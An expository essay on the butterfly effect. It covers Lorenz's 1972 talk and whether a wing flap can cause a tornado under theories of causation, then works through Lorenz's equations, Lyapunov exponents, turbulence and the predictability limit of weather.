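# The butterfly effect and causation: whether a wing flap can cause a distant tornado

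## What did Lorenz ask about the butterfly?

The butterfly effect is the idea that a disturbance as slight as the beat of an insect's wings can, given enough time, change the weather far away. The image comes from a talk by Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Washington, D.C., on December 29, 1972. In its title, he asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz prepared the text for a press release and first published it in the 1990s, as an appendix to his book *The Essence of Chaos*, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Edward Lorenz*. The text is short, cautiously worded and mostly about weather forecasting.

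In 1963, Lorenz wrote about a sea gull, repeating a colleague's objection that if the atmosphere were really so unstable, one flap of a gull's wings would alter the weather forever. Hilborn (2004), in *Sea gulls, butterflies, and grasshoppers*, traced the change to a butterfly to Philip Merilees, who organized the 1972 session and made up the title of Lorenz's talk while Lorenz was out of the country. Merilees wanted to draw an audience, and he liked the alliteration of butterfly with Brazil and tornado with Texas. Lorenz would have preferred the gull, according to *Chaos and the greenhouse warming*, a piece in the archive of the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research. Hilborn also found an earlier version of the idea in an 1898 book review, in which the physicist W. S. Franklin wrote that a grasshopper's flight in Montana might turn a storm from Philadelphia to New York. Merilees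 probably also chose the title's verb, "set off", which philosophers have since argued over, while Lorenz's own wording in the talk was more guarded.

### The two propositions

In *Predictability* (1972), Lorenz began by worrying that he would appear "frivolous", and offered two propositions to put the title in perspective. First, if a single flap can help to generate a tornado, so can every earlier and later flap of the same butterfly, the flaps of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of countless stronger creatures, including people. Second, a flap that can help to generate a tornado "can equally well be instrumental in preventing" one.

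The proposition about other creatures implies that the butterfly is not special. If the atmosphere is sensitive enough for its flap to matter, it is also sensitive enough for a door slammed the same afternoon to matter. The proposition about prevention implies that wing flaps do not tend to push the weather towards storms.

Lorenz also proposed, more broadly, that tiny disturbances neither raise nor lower the frequency of tornadoes and other weather events over the years. At most, they may change the order in which those events occur. Similarly, cutting a deck of cards once more before the deal changes who gets the aces but not how many there are. The number of tornadoes is less fixed than the number of aces, since an atmosphere without the butterfly would have about the same number only in the long run. Lorenz gave no derivation of his proposal in the talk.

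Lorenz also thought it uncertain whether small disturbances could do even that much. He was mainly interested in whether two weather situations that differ only by the immediate influence of one butterfly will, in general and after enough time, differ by as much as a tornado. This is a question about the stability of the atmosphere, and it no longer refers to Brazil, Texas or any particular date.

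### No second atmosphere

Medical researchers test a drug by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others. They couldn't run the same kind of test on the weather, because there is only one atmosphere. If someone releases a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado follows in Texas, nobody can observe the weather that would have occurred without the butterfly.

Lorenz argued against using a forecast as a substitute for the undisturbed weather. Suppose forecasters predict a calm day in Texas, someone releases the butterfly, and a tornado arrives. Forecasters do not know how many butterflies there are, where they are or which ones are flapping, so their forecast can show what would have happened without the butterfly only if such things make no difference to the weather. Anyone who uses the forecast in this way has already assumed that the answer to Lorenz's question is no.

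Repetition would not help much either. Researchers could release butterflies on randomly chosen days and count the tornadoes that follow. If Lorenz was right about frequencies, the counts would be about the same after those days as after others. But they would also be about the same if the atmosphere damped out every flap immediately, so the trial could not distinguish between the two possibilities.

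Theory and computer models are therefore needed to work out what would have happened otherwise. Lorenz described solving a set of equations for the atmosphere twice. One solution represents the real weather. The other starts from slightly different conditions, and the growing gap between the two simulates the error of a forecast made with a perfect method but imperfect observations. However, any answer is about the equations in the computer, which in 1972 were approximations simplified enough for the computers of the day to solve.

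Lorenz called the evidence for instability "overwhelming", though short of proof. Small errors in the coarse pattern of the weather, which ordinary observing stations pick up, doubled in about three days. Errors in fine detail, such as the positions of individual clouds, doubled in hours or less. Once the errors in fine detail had grown, they produced errors in the coarse pattern. He regarded this last finding, which relates to a paper he had published in 1969, as less firmly established than the others. Whether a butterfly can affect a distant tornado depends on it, because a wing flap disturbs the air only at a very fine scale.

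Lorenz still declined to answer the title question, partly because he doubted whether a flap's influence could spread through calm air or cross the equator. He told his audience that the answer would have to wait "a few more years", though he affirmed his faith in the instability of the atmosphere. The question was still unsettled when Campbell (2025) put it to specialists for National Geographic in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*. Roger Pielke Sr., an atmospheric scientist at Colorado State University, answered with "a categorical NO". Bo-Wen Shen, a mathematician at San Diego State University, called the butterfly a metaphor that nobody has proved or disproved. In 2024, Shen's team and the Oxford physicist Tim Palmer had argued in the magazine *Physics Today* about what "butterfly effect" means.

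### Two questions in one

Some of the trouble comes from the title, which combines two questions. The physical question is whether a difference as small as a wing flap can grow until there is a tornado in one course of events and none in the other. The conceptual question is whether, if it can, the flap is a cause of the tornado.

To see that these are separate, suppose we have two complete histories of the atmosphere that are identical up to the flap, and only the one with the flap contains the tornado. A skeptic could accept both histories and still refuse to call the flap a cause. The skeptic might point out that a great many other events that afternoon stand in the same relation to the tornado, or that flaps prevent as many tornadoes as they help along. No further measurement would settle the dispute, because both sides agree about what happened and what would have happened without the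 flap, but disagree about what it takes to be a cause. In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, the philosopher Brett Park applied several theories of causation to the butterfly and found that they give sharply different answers.

Pielke's "NO" answers the physical question. If he is right, the conceptual question no longer arises for butterflies, but it still arises for any disturbance just large enough to make a lasting difference to the weather. It also arises outside meteorology. Campbell describes a social media trend in which people tell how a missed train or a broken shoe led them to a future spouse, and remarks that such stories are closer to coincidence than to what Lorenz had in mind. That may be so, but the storyteller may still be right that the wedding would not have happened without the broken shoe, and the same conceptual question then arises about whether the shoe counts as a cause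 of the marriage.

### States, points and events

Lorenz noted in *Climatic Predictability* (1975) that people often identify the weather with the complete state of the atmosphere at one instant. A system's *state* is the full list of values that describe it at a given moment. For a swinging pendulum, the list has two numbers, its angle and its speed. For the atmosphere, it covers the temperature, pressure, moisture and wind at every place.

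A *deterministic system* is one whose complete state at one time fixes its state at every later time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls this "unique evolution", meaning that the same state always leads to the same history. The butterfly effect is easiest to state in a deterministic world, although popular accounts sometimes present it as a refutation of determinism, which is easy to confuse with predictability. If the same state could lead to different futures by chance, a tornado that appeared in one history and not in the other might have nothing to do with the flap. Whether the world is fundamentally deterministic is unsettled, largely because of quantum mechanics, so Park restricts the analysis to classical systems.

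*Phase space* is the set of all possible states of a system, where each state is a single point. The pendulum's phase space is a flat sheet with angle along one side and speed along the other. The atmosphere's works the same way but has far too many dimensions to draw. As the system changes over time, its point traces a curve called a trajectory. Park warns readers not to mistake this curve for the butterfly's flight path, because it represents the history of the whole weather system, including the butterfly. Two atmospheres that differ only by one flap are two points extremely close together, and the physical question is how far apart their trajectories eventually get.

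The step from one of those points to the other is a *perturbation*, a small change to a system's state that leaves everything else the same. A Tuesday with a flap and a Wednesday without one differ in countless other ways, so we can't learn the flap's effect by comparing their weather.

Park distinguishes throughout between a *micro-event*, which is an event in its exact physical detail, and a *macro-event*, which is an event described roughly enough that many exact versions count as it. "A tornado in Texas" is a macro-event, since the funnel could have been a little wider or a few yards further east and still have been a tornado in Texas. In phase space, a macro-event corresponds to a region of points. "The butterfly does not flap" is also a macro-event, because a butterfly can sit still in many slightly different ways. There are therefore many alternative histories without the flap, and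 the tornado may occur in some but not others.

### This flap, or flaps in general

A causal claim can be about one particular case or about a kind of case. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives "The drought caused the famine" as an example of the first and "Drowsy driving causes crashes" as an example of the second. "This flap caused this tornado" is likewise a claim about a particular case, while "Flaps cause tornadoes" is about a kind of case.

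Either sort of claim can be true without the other. If you reach for your cigarettes, knock over a bottle of ink and stain the carpet, your reaching caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes does not generally cause stained carpets. Conversely, the philosopher Ellery Eells observed that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, even though nobody has ever died that way. Philosophers disagree about which sort of claim is more basic, and Eells held that neither is.

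Lorenz's title can be read as a question about flaps and tornadoes in general or about a single case. His proposal about frequencies counts against the general claim, because it would be odd to say that flaps cause tornadoes if a world with more flaps had no more tornadoes. The proposal does not settle the single case, which is what Lorenz asks about when he restates the question in terms of two *particular* weather situations.

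Philosophers have mainly used two relations to analyze such claims. One is *counterfactual dependence*, which holds between two events when the second would not have occurred had the first not occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of Gretta, who cracks an egg at eight o'clock, fries it and eats it for breakfast. Had she not cracked it, she would not have eaten it, so the eating depends on the cracking. To judge this, we keep the past as it was until just before eight, change only the cracking, and let events run on from there. We do not reason backwards to an earlier difference, such as Gretta waking up without an appetite. David Lewis built the best-known theory of this kind in 1973, starting from the thought that a cause is "something that makes a difference" to what happens.

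An event C *raises the probability* of an event E when E is more likely given C than without it. This is written P(E | C) > P(E | not C), where P(E | C) is the probability of E given C. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) also uses, is smoking. Some smokers never develop lung cancer and some non-smokers do, but smokers are more likely to develop it. We can't tell from this general fact alone whether a particular smoker's cancer came from cigarettes.

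The inequality alone is not enough for causation either. A storm is more likely when the mercury in a barometer falls, but the falling mercury does not cause the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Defenders of probabilistic theories therefore compare cases with the same relevant background conditions. Once we know that the pressure has dropped, the barometer reading does not change the probability of a storm.

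## How does chaos make a tiny difference large?

Lorenz first saw a tiny difference grow large while running a model of the atmosphere with twelve variables, on a computer that took about a minute to simulate a day. To look at one stretch in more detail, he stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers it had printed earlier and set it running again. Those numbers were slightly different from the ones the computer had originally used, because he had rounded them in the printout to save space. An hour later, the computer had simulated about two months of weather, and the new numbers looked nothing like the old ones.

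In *The Essence of Chaos* (1993), Lorenz recalled suspecting a weak vacuum tube. But the two printouts diverged gradually, whereas a fault would have made them differ suddenly. The new values at first repeated the old ones, then differed by a unit or so in the last decimal place, then in the place before that. The differences doubled about every four days until all resemblance disappeared in the second month. The printout showed only three decimal places, while the computer had been working with more. Campbell gives one of the numbers as .506127, which Lorenz re-entered as .506. Campbell dates the episode to 1961, although Lorenz recalled describing it at a meeting in Tokyo in 1960.

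Steady doubling is enough to explain the timing. Dropping the last three digits changed the number by 0.000127. If the model's variables typically vary by about one unit, the difference must double about 13 times to become that large. At four days per doubling, this takes about 52 days, which falls in the second month.

### Three equations for a heated fluid

Lorenz wanted a simpler system in which he could work out exactly what was happening. In 1961 the meteorologist Barry Saltzman showed him seven equations for convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below, and one solution that refused to settle down. Four of the seven variables soon became very small, so Lorenz kept only the other three. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, gave the equations for them, in which dX/dt is the rate at which X changes:

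dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = −XZ + rX − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is the strength of the circulation, and its sign gives the direction in which the fluid turns. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents. Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady decrease with height. The other three letters are constants. Lorenz set σ, the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its thermal conductivity, to 10, which is roughly right for water. He set r, the strength of the heating relative to the level at which convection begins, to 28, and b, which depends on the shape of the circulating rolls, to 8/3. He was lucky that Saltzman had water in mind, because with σ = 1, a natural choice for air, the solutions would have repeated themselves, and Lorenz thought he would probably never have chosen the equations.

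The products XZ and XY make the equations nonlinear. In a linear system with friction, constant heating eventually produces a constant response, but here it produces motion that never settles. The fluid circulates in one direction with growing oscillations, reverses, goes through one or more oscillations the other way, and reverses again at irregular intervals. In phase space, the trajectory spirals around one of two points and then crosses over to the other. The equations contain no random term, so all the irregularity comes from the deterministic rules.

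Lorenz also gave a general argument that such irregularity requires small differences to grow. Once past any temporary start-up behavior, a trajectory that stays within a bounded region must eventually come very close to a state it has already visited. If the trajectory is stable, meaning that anything starting close enough to it stays close, it must then keep following its own earlier course, which makes it at least approximately periodic. A trajectory that never settles into repetition must therefore be unstable. Lorenz thought this was his main result until a reviewer pointed him to a textbook that traced versions of it back to the mathematician Philip Franklin in 1929.

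The three equations leave out nearly everything about the weather. Palmer (2024) points out in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that they do not describe how motions of different sizes affect one another, so they can't show whether a small eddy disturbs a large storm. The equations still show that a deterministic system with only three variables can magnify small differences.

### Tucker's proof

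For almost four decades, the evidence that Lorenz's equations are chaotic came mainly from computer runs. These runs were imperfect evidence because the equations magnify rounding errors, so a computed trajectory soon diverges from the true trajectory with the same starting point. The mathematician Steven Smale included the question of whether the equations are chaotic in a list of problems for the twenty-first century, and Tucker (2002) proved that they are, with computer assistance, in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*.

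Tucker's program followed small regions of phase space instead of single points. He placed a flat sheet across the flow at Z = 27 and divided the relevant part of it into small rectangles. The program followed each rectangle until it came back to the sheet. It stored every quantity as an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up so the true value always lay inside. Rounding errors could therefore make the intervals too wide but could not make the conclusion false.

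The program confirmed that every rectangle landed back inside the region it started from, except for the points that flow into the state of rest, where X, Y and Z are all zero. It also attached a narrow fan of directions to each rectangle and confirmed that small differences in those directions eventually grow exponentially. Near the state of rest, the flow becomes so slow that the numerical method would have failed. Tucker stopped the program there and switched to coordinates in which the equations are almost linear, which let him estimate the motion without a computer.

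Tucker proved that, for the values Lorenz used, the equations have a strange attractor. An *attractor* is a set of states that trajectories starting nearby approach and then stay close to, and this one is *strange* because it consists of infinitely many thin layers. Almost all neighboring points on it separate exponentially fast until they are on opposite sides of the attractor. Tucker also proved that the attractor still exists when the three constants change slightly, so the chaos does not depend on setting r to exactly 28.

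### Defining and measuring the growth

A system has *sensitive dependence* if there is a fixed distance D, greater than zero, such that every state x has states arbitrarily close to it whose trajectories are at some later time more than D away from the trajectory of x.

The definition uses the same D for every δ, so starting the two states closer together never guarantees that they will stay within D of each other. For the weather, D could be the difference between a tornado and a quiet afternoon. The definition requires that at least one nearby state moves more than D away, not that all of them do.

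A small difference can also grow slowly. Two frictionless pendulums that swing at slightly different frequencies eventually get out of step, but the gap grows only in proportion to time. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics*, considers a frequency difference of 10⁻³⁵ per second in a regular system like this. After 10¹⁸ seconds, roughly the age of the universe, the gap is only about 10⁻¹⁷. In a chaotic system, the gap grows exponentially, at a rate measured by the Lyapunov exponent.

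Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, define the Lyapunov exponent λ with two limits:

λ = lim(t → ∞) lim(δ₀ → 0) (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀)

Here δ₀ is the initial difference between two states, δ(t) is the difference at time t, and ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio δ(t)/δ₀ is the factor by which the difference has grown. The logarithm of this factor, divided by t, is the average growth rate.

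We take the inner limit first, making the initial difference δ₀ smaller and smaller for a fixed time t, so that the two states stay extremely close for the whole period. Then we let t increase. If we instead kept δ₀ fixed as t increased, the difference would stop growing once it was about as large as the attractor. The logarithm would then be bounded while t kept increasing, so the formula could never give a positive rate, even for a strongly chaotic system.

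The growth law follows from the fact that very small differences behave proportionally, so that doubling the initial difference doubles the later one. The difference therefore grows, on average, at a rate proportional to its own size, or dδ/dt = λδ. The solution is

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

To find out how long a forecast stays useful, choose the largest error you can tolerate, Δ, and ask when the difference reaches it. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ, dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives

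T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because of the logarithm, more accurate measurements extend a forecast only slowly. Making the initial error ten times smaller always adds the same amount of time, about 2.3/λ, however accurate the measurements already were.

The difference between two runs cannot keep growing exponentially, because the states of the atmosphere stay within bounds. Growth slows as the difference becomes comparable in size to the attractor, and stops at saturation, when the two runs differ as much as two randomly chosen states. Valadão and colleagues note that in a system like Lorenz's, with one characteristic size and speed of motion, growth is exponential as long as the difference is much smaller than the attractor. Turbulent air is more complicated because it contains eddies of many sizes, each amplifying differences at its own rate.

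### Doubling a number

The doubling map is a much simpler chaotic system that we can work through by hand. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part, which is written x → 2x mod 1. Applied repeatedly to 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. Lorenz used a similar rule in 1963. He had noticed that each peak in Z determines the next one, and he idealized this relation as a rule that doubles numbers below 1/2 and replaces any larger number x with 2 − 2x.

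The reason for the chaos is easiest to see in binary, where the digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal. Dropping the whole-number part then deletes the digit that crossed the point, so 0.1011 becomes 1.011 and then 0.011.

Changing the 31st binary digit of the starting number changes the number by 2⁻³¹, or about one part in two billion. The difference doubles at every step, so it is 2⁻³⁰ after one step and 1/2 after 30. By then the altered digit has reached first place, where it determines whether the number is in the upper or lower half of the range. This doubling corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

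Someone who knows the first 30 digits can predict which half the number will be in at the start and for the next 29 steps, but not at the 30th. Each further digit extends the prediction by one step, which matches the logarithmic formula. The digit that determines the 30th step was there from the beginning, too far along the number for anyone to have measured it, so the process involves no randomness.

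If only the 31st digit changed, the difference disappears one step later, when that digit drops off and the two sequences become identical. A typical perturbation also changes the later digits, so the sequences keep differing. In Lorenz's equations, two different trajectories can get very close but never merge, because only one trajectory passes through each point of phase space.

### Sixty days from one millionth

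The same arithmetic applies to errors in the coarse pattern of the weather, for which Lorenz gave a doubling time of about three days in 1972. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so an error that starts at one millionth of its saturation size takes about 60 days to saturate. Halving the initial error adds one doubling, which delays saturation by about three days. Making it a thousand times smaller delays saturation by only about 30 days.

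Real forecasts fail well before 60 days. The calculation assumes that the error doubles at a constant rate and is entirely in the coarse pattern, so it leaves out the faster-growing errors in fine detail.

Scientists often express the growth rate λ as a *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ, the time a small difference takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72. If the difference doubles in three days, then e^(3λ) = 2, so λ is about 0.23 per day and the Lyapunov time is about 4.3 days. This figure applies only to errors in the coarse pattern. In a turbulent fluid, the strictly defined Lyapunov exponent is the growth rate of errors in the smallest eddies, which are the fastest motions.

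The Lyapunov time is easy to confuse with the predictability horizon, which Palmer puts at about two weeks on average for day-to-day weather. Unlike the Lyapunov time, the horizon depends on the size of the initial error. A paper that gives two weeks as the Lyapunov time of the atmosphere has probably quoted the horizon by mistake. If the Lyapunov time really were two weeks, errors would take almost ten days to double, and our error of one millionth would take more than six months to saturate instead of two months.

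### An electron at the edge of the universe

The physicist Michael Berry calculated how small a disturbance could be and still affect the molecules in air. His example was the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (Palmer, 2023) repeats the calculation, starting with a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy.

A simple model treats air molecules as hard balls with a radius R of about 10⁻¹⁰ meters, which travel a distance l of about 10⁻⁷ meters between collisions. If a molecule leaves one collision at an angle that is off by a tiny amount θ, it reaches the next one displaced sideways by about lθ. Because the ball it hits is round, this displacement changes the rebound angle by about lθ/R. Each collision therefore multiplies the error in the angle by about l/R, which is about 1,000.

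The butterfly in Andromeda moves its wing by a centimeter, which changes its gravitational pull on a molecule in our atmosphere. Palmer estimates that this alters the molecule's direction at the first collision by about 10⁻⁹⁰ radians. Thirty collisions multiply the error by 10⁹⁰, and by then the molecule is moving in a completely different direction. Palmer estimates that the uncertain position of one electron at the edge of the visible universe would have the same effect after about 50 collisions. That takes about 50 billionths of a second, with a billionth of a second between collisions.

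These counts are rough. For example, a pull that moved all the molecules equally would not change which of them collide, so only the difference in pull between neighboring molecules should count. Correcting for this adds about ten collisions for the Andromedan butterfly. But such details hardly affect the result, because making the initial deflection a million times smaller adds only two collisions. Givental gets a similar number with a different calculation. He starts with an uncertainty of 10⁻³⁵ meters, and many physicists doubt that distance means anything below that length. He cautiously assumes that each collision multiplies the uncertainty by only ten, so it reaches everyday size after 35 collisions.

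Nobody has observed this effect. The calculation treats molecules as hard balls, but real molecules obey quantum mechanics, which makes their positions uncertain by far more than a distant electron could shift them. The calculation still shows that, in classical physics, we could never isolate a gas well enough to predict the paths of its molecules for long.

The collision count shows much less about the weather. Wind, temperature and pressure are averages over enormous numbers of molecules, so they can stay the same even when every molecule ends up somewhere else. Palmer also says that disturbing the molecules makes a large weather pattern uncertain within only a couple of weeks. For that to happen, the difference would have to grow from the size of molecules to the size of storms without friction wiping it out, and the collision count does not show whether it can.

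### Differences that shrink

In a system with sensitive dependence, how soon a small difference grows depends on the starting state. Palmer illustrates this by placing a small ring of starting states at different points on Lorenz's attractor. From one point the ring does not grow at all, from another it stretches into a banana shape, and from a third, almost midway between the attractor's two lobes, it spreads so widely that nobody could predict which lobe the system will be in. Weather forecasters use this variation by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the forecasts stay close together, the atmosphere is in a predictable state and the forecasters can be more confident.

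A difference can also shrink before it grows, as Valadão and colleagues point out. Givental allows that even in the gas of hard balls, where errors grow very quickly, a single collision may occasionally reduce the uncertainty. Both are consistent with a positive Lyapunov exponent, because the exponent is a long-run average.

Differences also don't grow in every direction of phase space. In Lorenz's 1963 model, they mostly shrink. Tucker calculates that a small volume of states contracts almost a millionfold in each unit of the model's time. The average growth rates in the three directions must add up to −13.7, so growth in one direction requires much stronger contraction in the others. A small ball of starting states becomes a long, thin thread. Two states that differ only in a contracting direction approach each other so quickly that, as Lorenz observed, they appear to merge. Tucker also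 found large regions where differences across his sheet shrink in all directions between one crossing and the next, although strong growth at other crossings makes up for it.

A wing flap would change the atmosphere in many of these directions at once. The parts of the change in contracting directions fade, while any part in a growing direction eventually takes over. If that part is only a thousandth of the whole, it needs about ten more doublings to reach a given size than if the whole change were in the growing direction. In a chaotic system, a change fades for good only if no part of it is in a growing direction, which is very unlikely unless someone designed it that way.

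## Can weather become unpredictable in a fixed time, however small the first error?

In Lorenz's 1963 model, a forecast can stay accurate for as long as you like if the first error is small enough. Six years later, in *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion*, Lorenz proposed that this may not be true of fluids like the atmosphere. Two states of such a fluid that differ by a small error would become as different as two randomly chosen states within a fixed time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

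As the first error δ₀ shrinks to zero, the predictability horizon would therefore approach a finite limit instead of growing indefinitely. Palmer calls this "the real butterfly effect" and argues that Lorenz was informally describing it in his 1972 talk. Lorenz thought that such fluids would be "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Their complete state would still determine their future, but nobody could tell this beyond the limit, because any initial error would ruin the forecast.

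Suppose there is a fixed limit on how long weather stays predictable, however small the first error. A butterfly's flap a million times gentler than an ordinary one would then change the large-scale weather hardly any later, provided friction did not erase the flap's effect first.

### Errors saturate in small eddies first

Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, from gusts a kilometer across down to swirls of about a millimeter. Large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass their energy down, until viscosity turns the motion of the smallest into heat. In 1941 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed that, between these extremes, an eddy's typical speed u depends only on its size ℓ and on ε, the energy per kilogram that flows down through the sizes each second. Only one combination of the two has the units of a speed, so

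u ≈ (εℓ)^(1/3)

An eddy's turnover time, in which it goes round roughly once, is its size divided by its speed:

τ = ℓ/u ≈ ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

An eddy eight times smaller therefore turns over four times as fast. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) take ε to be 0.04 m²/s³ for air near the ground. With that value, an eddy a kilometer across turns over in about five minutes, and one a meter across in about three seconds.

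Suppose we know the wind perfectly except for eddies smaller than a meter, about which we know nothing. Within a few seconds, these small eddies disturb the one-meter eddies so unpredictably that our forecast of them is no better than a guess. Our forecast of the two-meter eddies fails next, a little more slowly, and then our forecast of the four-meter ones. The error spreads from small eddies to large ones, opposite to the direction in which energy moves.

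### Two sums that stay finite

Palmer illustrates the ceiling with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes about 10 km wide and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose the observations are perfect and the forecasts are good for seven days. If we halve the width of the boxes, the remaining errors are in smaller motions, where they grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement gains us only half of seven days. The next halving gains a quarter of seven days, and so on:

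7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 7 × 2 = 14 days

Suppose a weather model can forecast one week ahead, and shrinking its grid boxes adds half a week, then a quarter of a week, and so on, with each step adding half as much time as the one before. Each addition covers half the remaining distance to two weeks, so the total never passes two weeks. Even a model with infinitely small boxes would fail after that.

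Palmer chose the factor of two to make the arithmetic easy. If errors grow at a rate set by Kolmogorov's turnover times, each halving of size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, and the sum that starts with the same seven days comes to about 19 days instead of 14. Both sums are finite, but the 14 days are therefore an illustration rather than an estimate of the real forecast horizon.

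The meteorologist Douglas Lilly added up the turnover times directly, in an argument that Valadão and colleagues retell. Lilly assumed that an error in eddies of one size takes about one turnover time to spoil the eddies of the next size up. If T₀ is the turnover time of the largest eddies and each size is half the one above it, the total time for an error to climb from infinitely small eddies to the largest is

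T = T₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.16 + …) = T₀/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T₀

An error that starts in infinitely small eddies takes about 13 minutes to reach kilometer-wide eddies near the ground. It spends nearly all of that time growing through the largest few eddy sizes. An error that starts in eddies a meter across arrives only about five seconds sooner, so measuring everything smaller than a meter would extend the forecast by only about five seconds.

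The sum is finite only because smaller eddies turn over faster by a constant factor. If eddies of every size took equally long, each halving would add as much time as the last, and the total would have no upper limit. Lilly's assumption that each step takes one turnover time is a physically reasonable rule of thumb, but he did not derive it from the equations for a fluid.

### A growth rate that depends on the size of the error

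The ordinary Lyapunov exponent is of little use here, because in a turbulent fluid it measures growth only in the smallest and fastest eddies. Valadão and colleagues therefore use a *finite-size Lyapunov exponent*, which gives a separate growth rate for each size of error. To measure it, they start with two versions of a flow whose velocities differ by δ, and record how long the difference takes to grow by a fixed factor r, such as 2. They average this time, τ(δ), over many trials and define

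λ(δ) = ln r / ⟨τ(δ)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the average. In a system like Lorenz's three equations, λ(δ) is the same for all small errors and falls to zero as they saturate. Turbulence has two regimes. The boundary between them is the typical speed u_η of eddies at the *dissipative scale*, the size below which viscosity turns movement into heat faster than the flow can amplify it. With the values Bandak and colleagues use for air near the ground, the dissipative scale is about half a millimeter and u_η is about 3 cm per second.

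For errors much smaller than u_η, growth is exponential at a fixed rate:

λ(δ) ≈ √Re / T₀

Re is the *Reynolds number*, the speed of the largest eddies times their size, divided by the viscosity. It is about 230 million for air near the ground, which makes the growth rate about 50 per second.

For errors between u_η and the speed of the largest eddies, the rate depends on the error itself:

λ(δ) ≈ ε/δ²

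An error of 1 m per second grows at a rate of about 0.04 per second, and an error of 10 cm per second grows at a hundred times that rate. In this formula, the growth rate does not depend on viscosity. Valadão and colleagues confirmed this by running simulations with two viscosities, one a hundred times the other, and finding the same growth rates in this range.

The ceiling follows from the second formula in two steps. An error grows at its rate times its size, so dδ/dt = ε/δ, which means that δ² increases steadily with time. Up to a numerical factor, the time to grow from δ₀ to Δ is then

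T ≈ (Δ² − δ₀²)/ε

If the initial error δ₀ is zero, the time T is still only Δ²/ε. In ordinary chaos, T is (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀), which goes to infinity as δ₀ goes to zero.

Strictly, we can't set δ₀ to zero here, because the second formula fails below u_η. Errors smaller than that follow the ordinary exponential law, so reducing them does extend the forecast, but by extremely little. At a growth rate of 50 per second, one more second of forecast requires an error about 10²² times smaller. Five more minutes would require dividing the error by a number with more than 6,000 digits.

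Long before that, the forecaster would run into thermal noise, the random fluctuations caused by the motion of the air's molecules. In a parcel of air half a millimeter across, these fluctuations are a few millionths of a meter per second and would take about a fifth of a second to grow to u_η. So Lorenz's claim is not exactly true of a fluid with viscosity, but it is true of the air for practical purposes.

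### More than one future from one state

The claim could be exactly true in the limit where the viscosity goes to zero. Physicists call the behavior they expect there *spontaneous stochasticity*. Suppose we run a flow many times from the same starting state, adding different, very weak noise each time. In ordinary chaos, if we make the noise weak enough, all the runs agree at any given later time. In a spontaneously stochastic system, the runs still spread over the same range of outcomes as we reduce both the noise and the viscosity toward zero.

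The simplest example concerns two specks of dust in turbulent air. By Kolmogorov's formula, the difference in wind speed between two points grows as the cube root of the distance r between them, so in suitable units the specks separate according to

dr/dt = r^(1/3)

If the specks start at the same point, one solution is that r stays at zero forever. Another is r = (2t/3)^(3/2), in which they separate at once. The equation allows both, so the present state no longer determines the future. In 1926 Lewis Fry Richardson found from balloon records that the average squared separation grows as the cube of the time, which matches the second solution. Viscosity restores a unique solution by smoothing the wind over very short distances. Specks that start at exactly the same point then stay together, unless some noise separates them.

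A similar ambiguity affects the flow itself. The Euler equations describe a fluid with no viscosity, and mathematicians have proved that they have infinitely many solutions for each of a large class of rough starting flows. Bandak and colleagues argue that Lorenz's 1969 claim must be about these equations, since the equations for a viscous fluid behave this way only when they include a small, continual disturbance.

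It may seem odd that an arbitrarily small disturbance can give a very different result from no disturbance. Palmer illustrates this with an example from Berry. Finding half a maggot in an apple you have bitten is unpleasant, and finding a quarter is worse, because you have eaten more. The smaller the remaining piece, the worse it gets, but if you find no maggot at all, you have probably eaten none.

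### Thermal noise in a shell model

Bandak and colleagues asked whether thermal noise alone could make large eddies unpredictable. Full simulations with thermal noise have reached Reynolds numbers of only about 500, so they used a *shell model*, which represents all the eddies of one size, or shell, by a single complex number. Each shell's size is half that of the one before. In the version they used, the Sabra model, the way each number changes depends on the two nearest shells on each side. Viscosity acts mainly on the smallest shells, and a steady force supplies energy at the largest. Forty shells can cover sizes from a kilometer to below a millimeter.

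They added random noise as strong as the thermal noise in air at 300 kelvin. The largest eddies were a kilometer across and moved at 3.4 m per second. In units based on those eddies, the noise strength is about 10⁻³⁹, which is why engineers normally leave it out. The researchers then ran the model repeatedly from the same starting state, changing only the noise.

The runs diverged. At first the differences grew in proportion to time, as the noise accumulated. They then grew exponentially for a short time among the smallest eddies, before spreading upward from each size to the next. As the researchers raised the Reynolds number from about 6 million to 100 million, the range of speeds in one shell at a fixed time settled into the same broad distribution. The noise acting directly on that shell could have produced at most a ten-thousandth of the spread. Without the noise, every run was identical.

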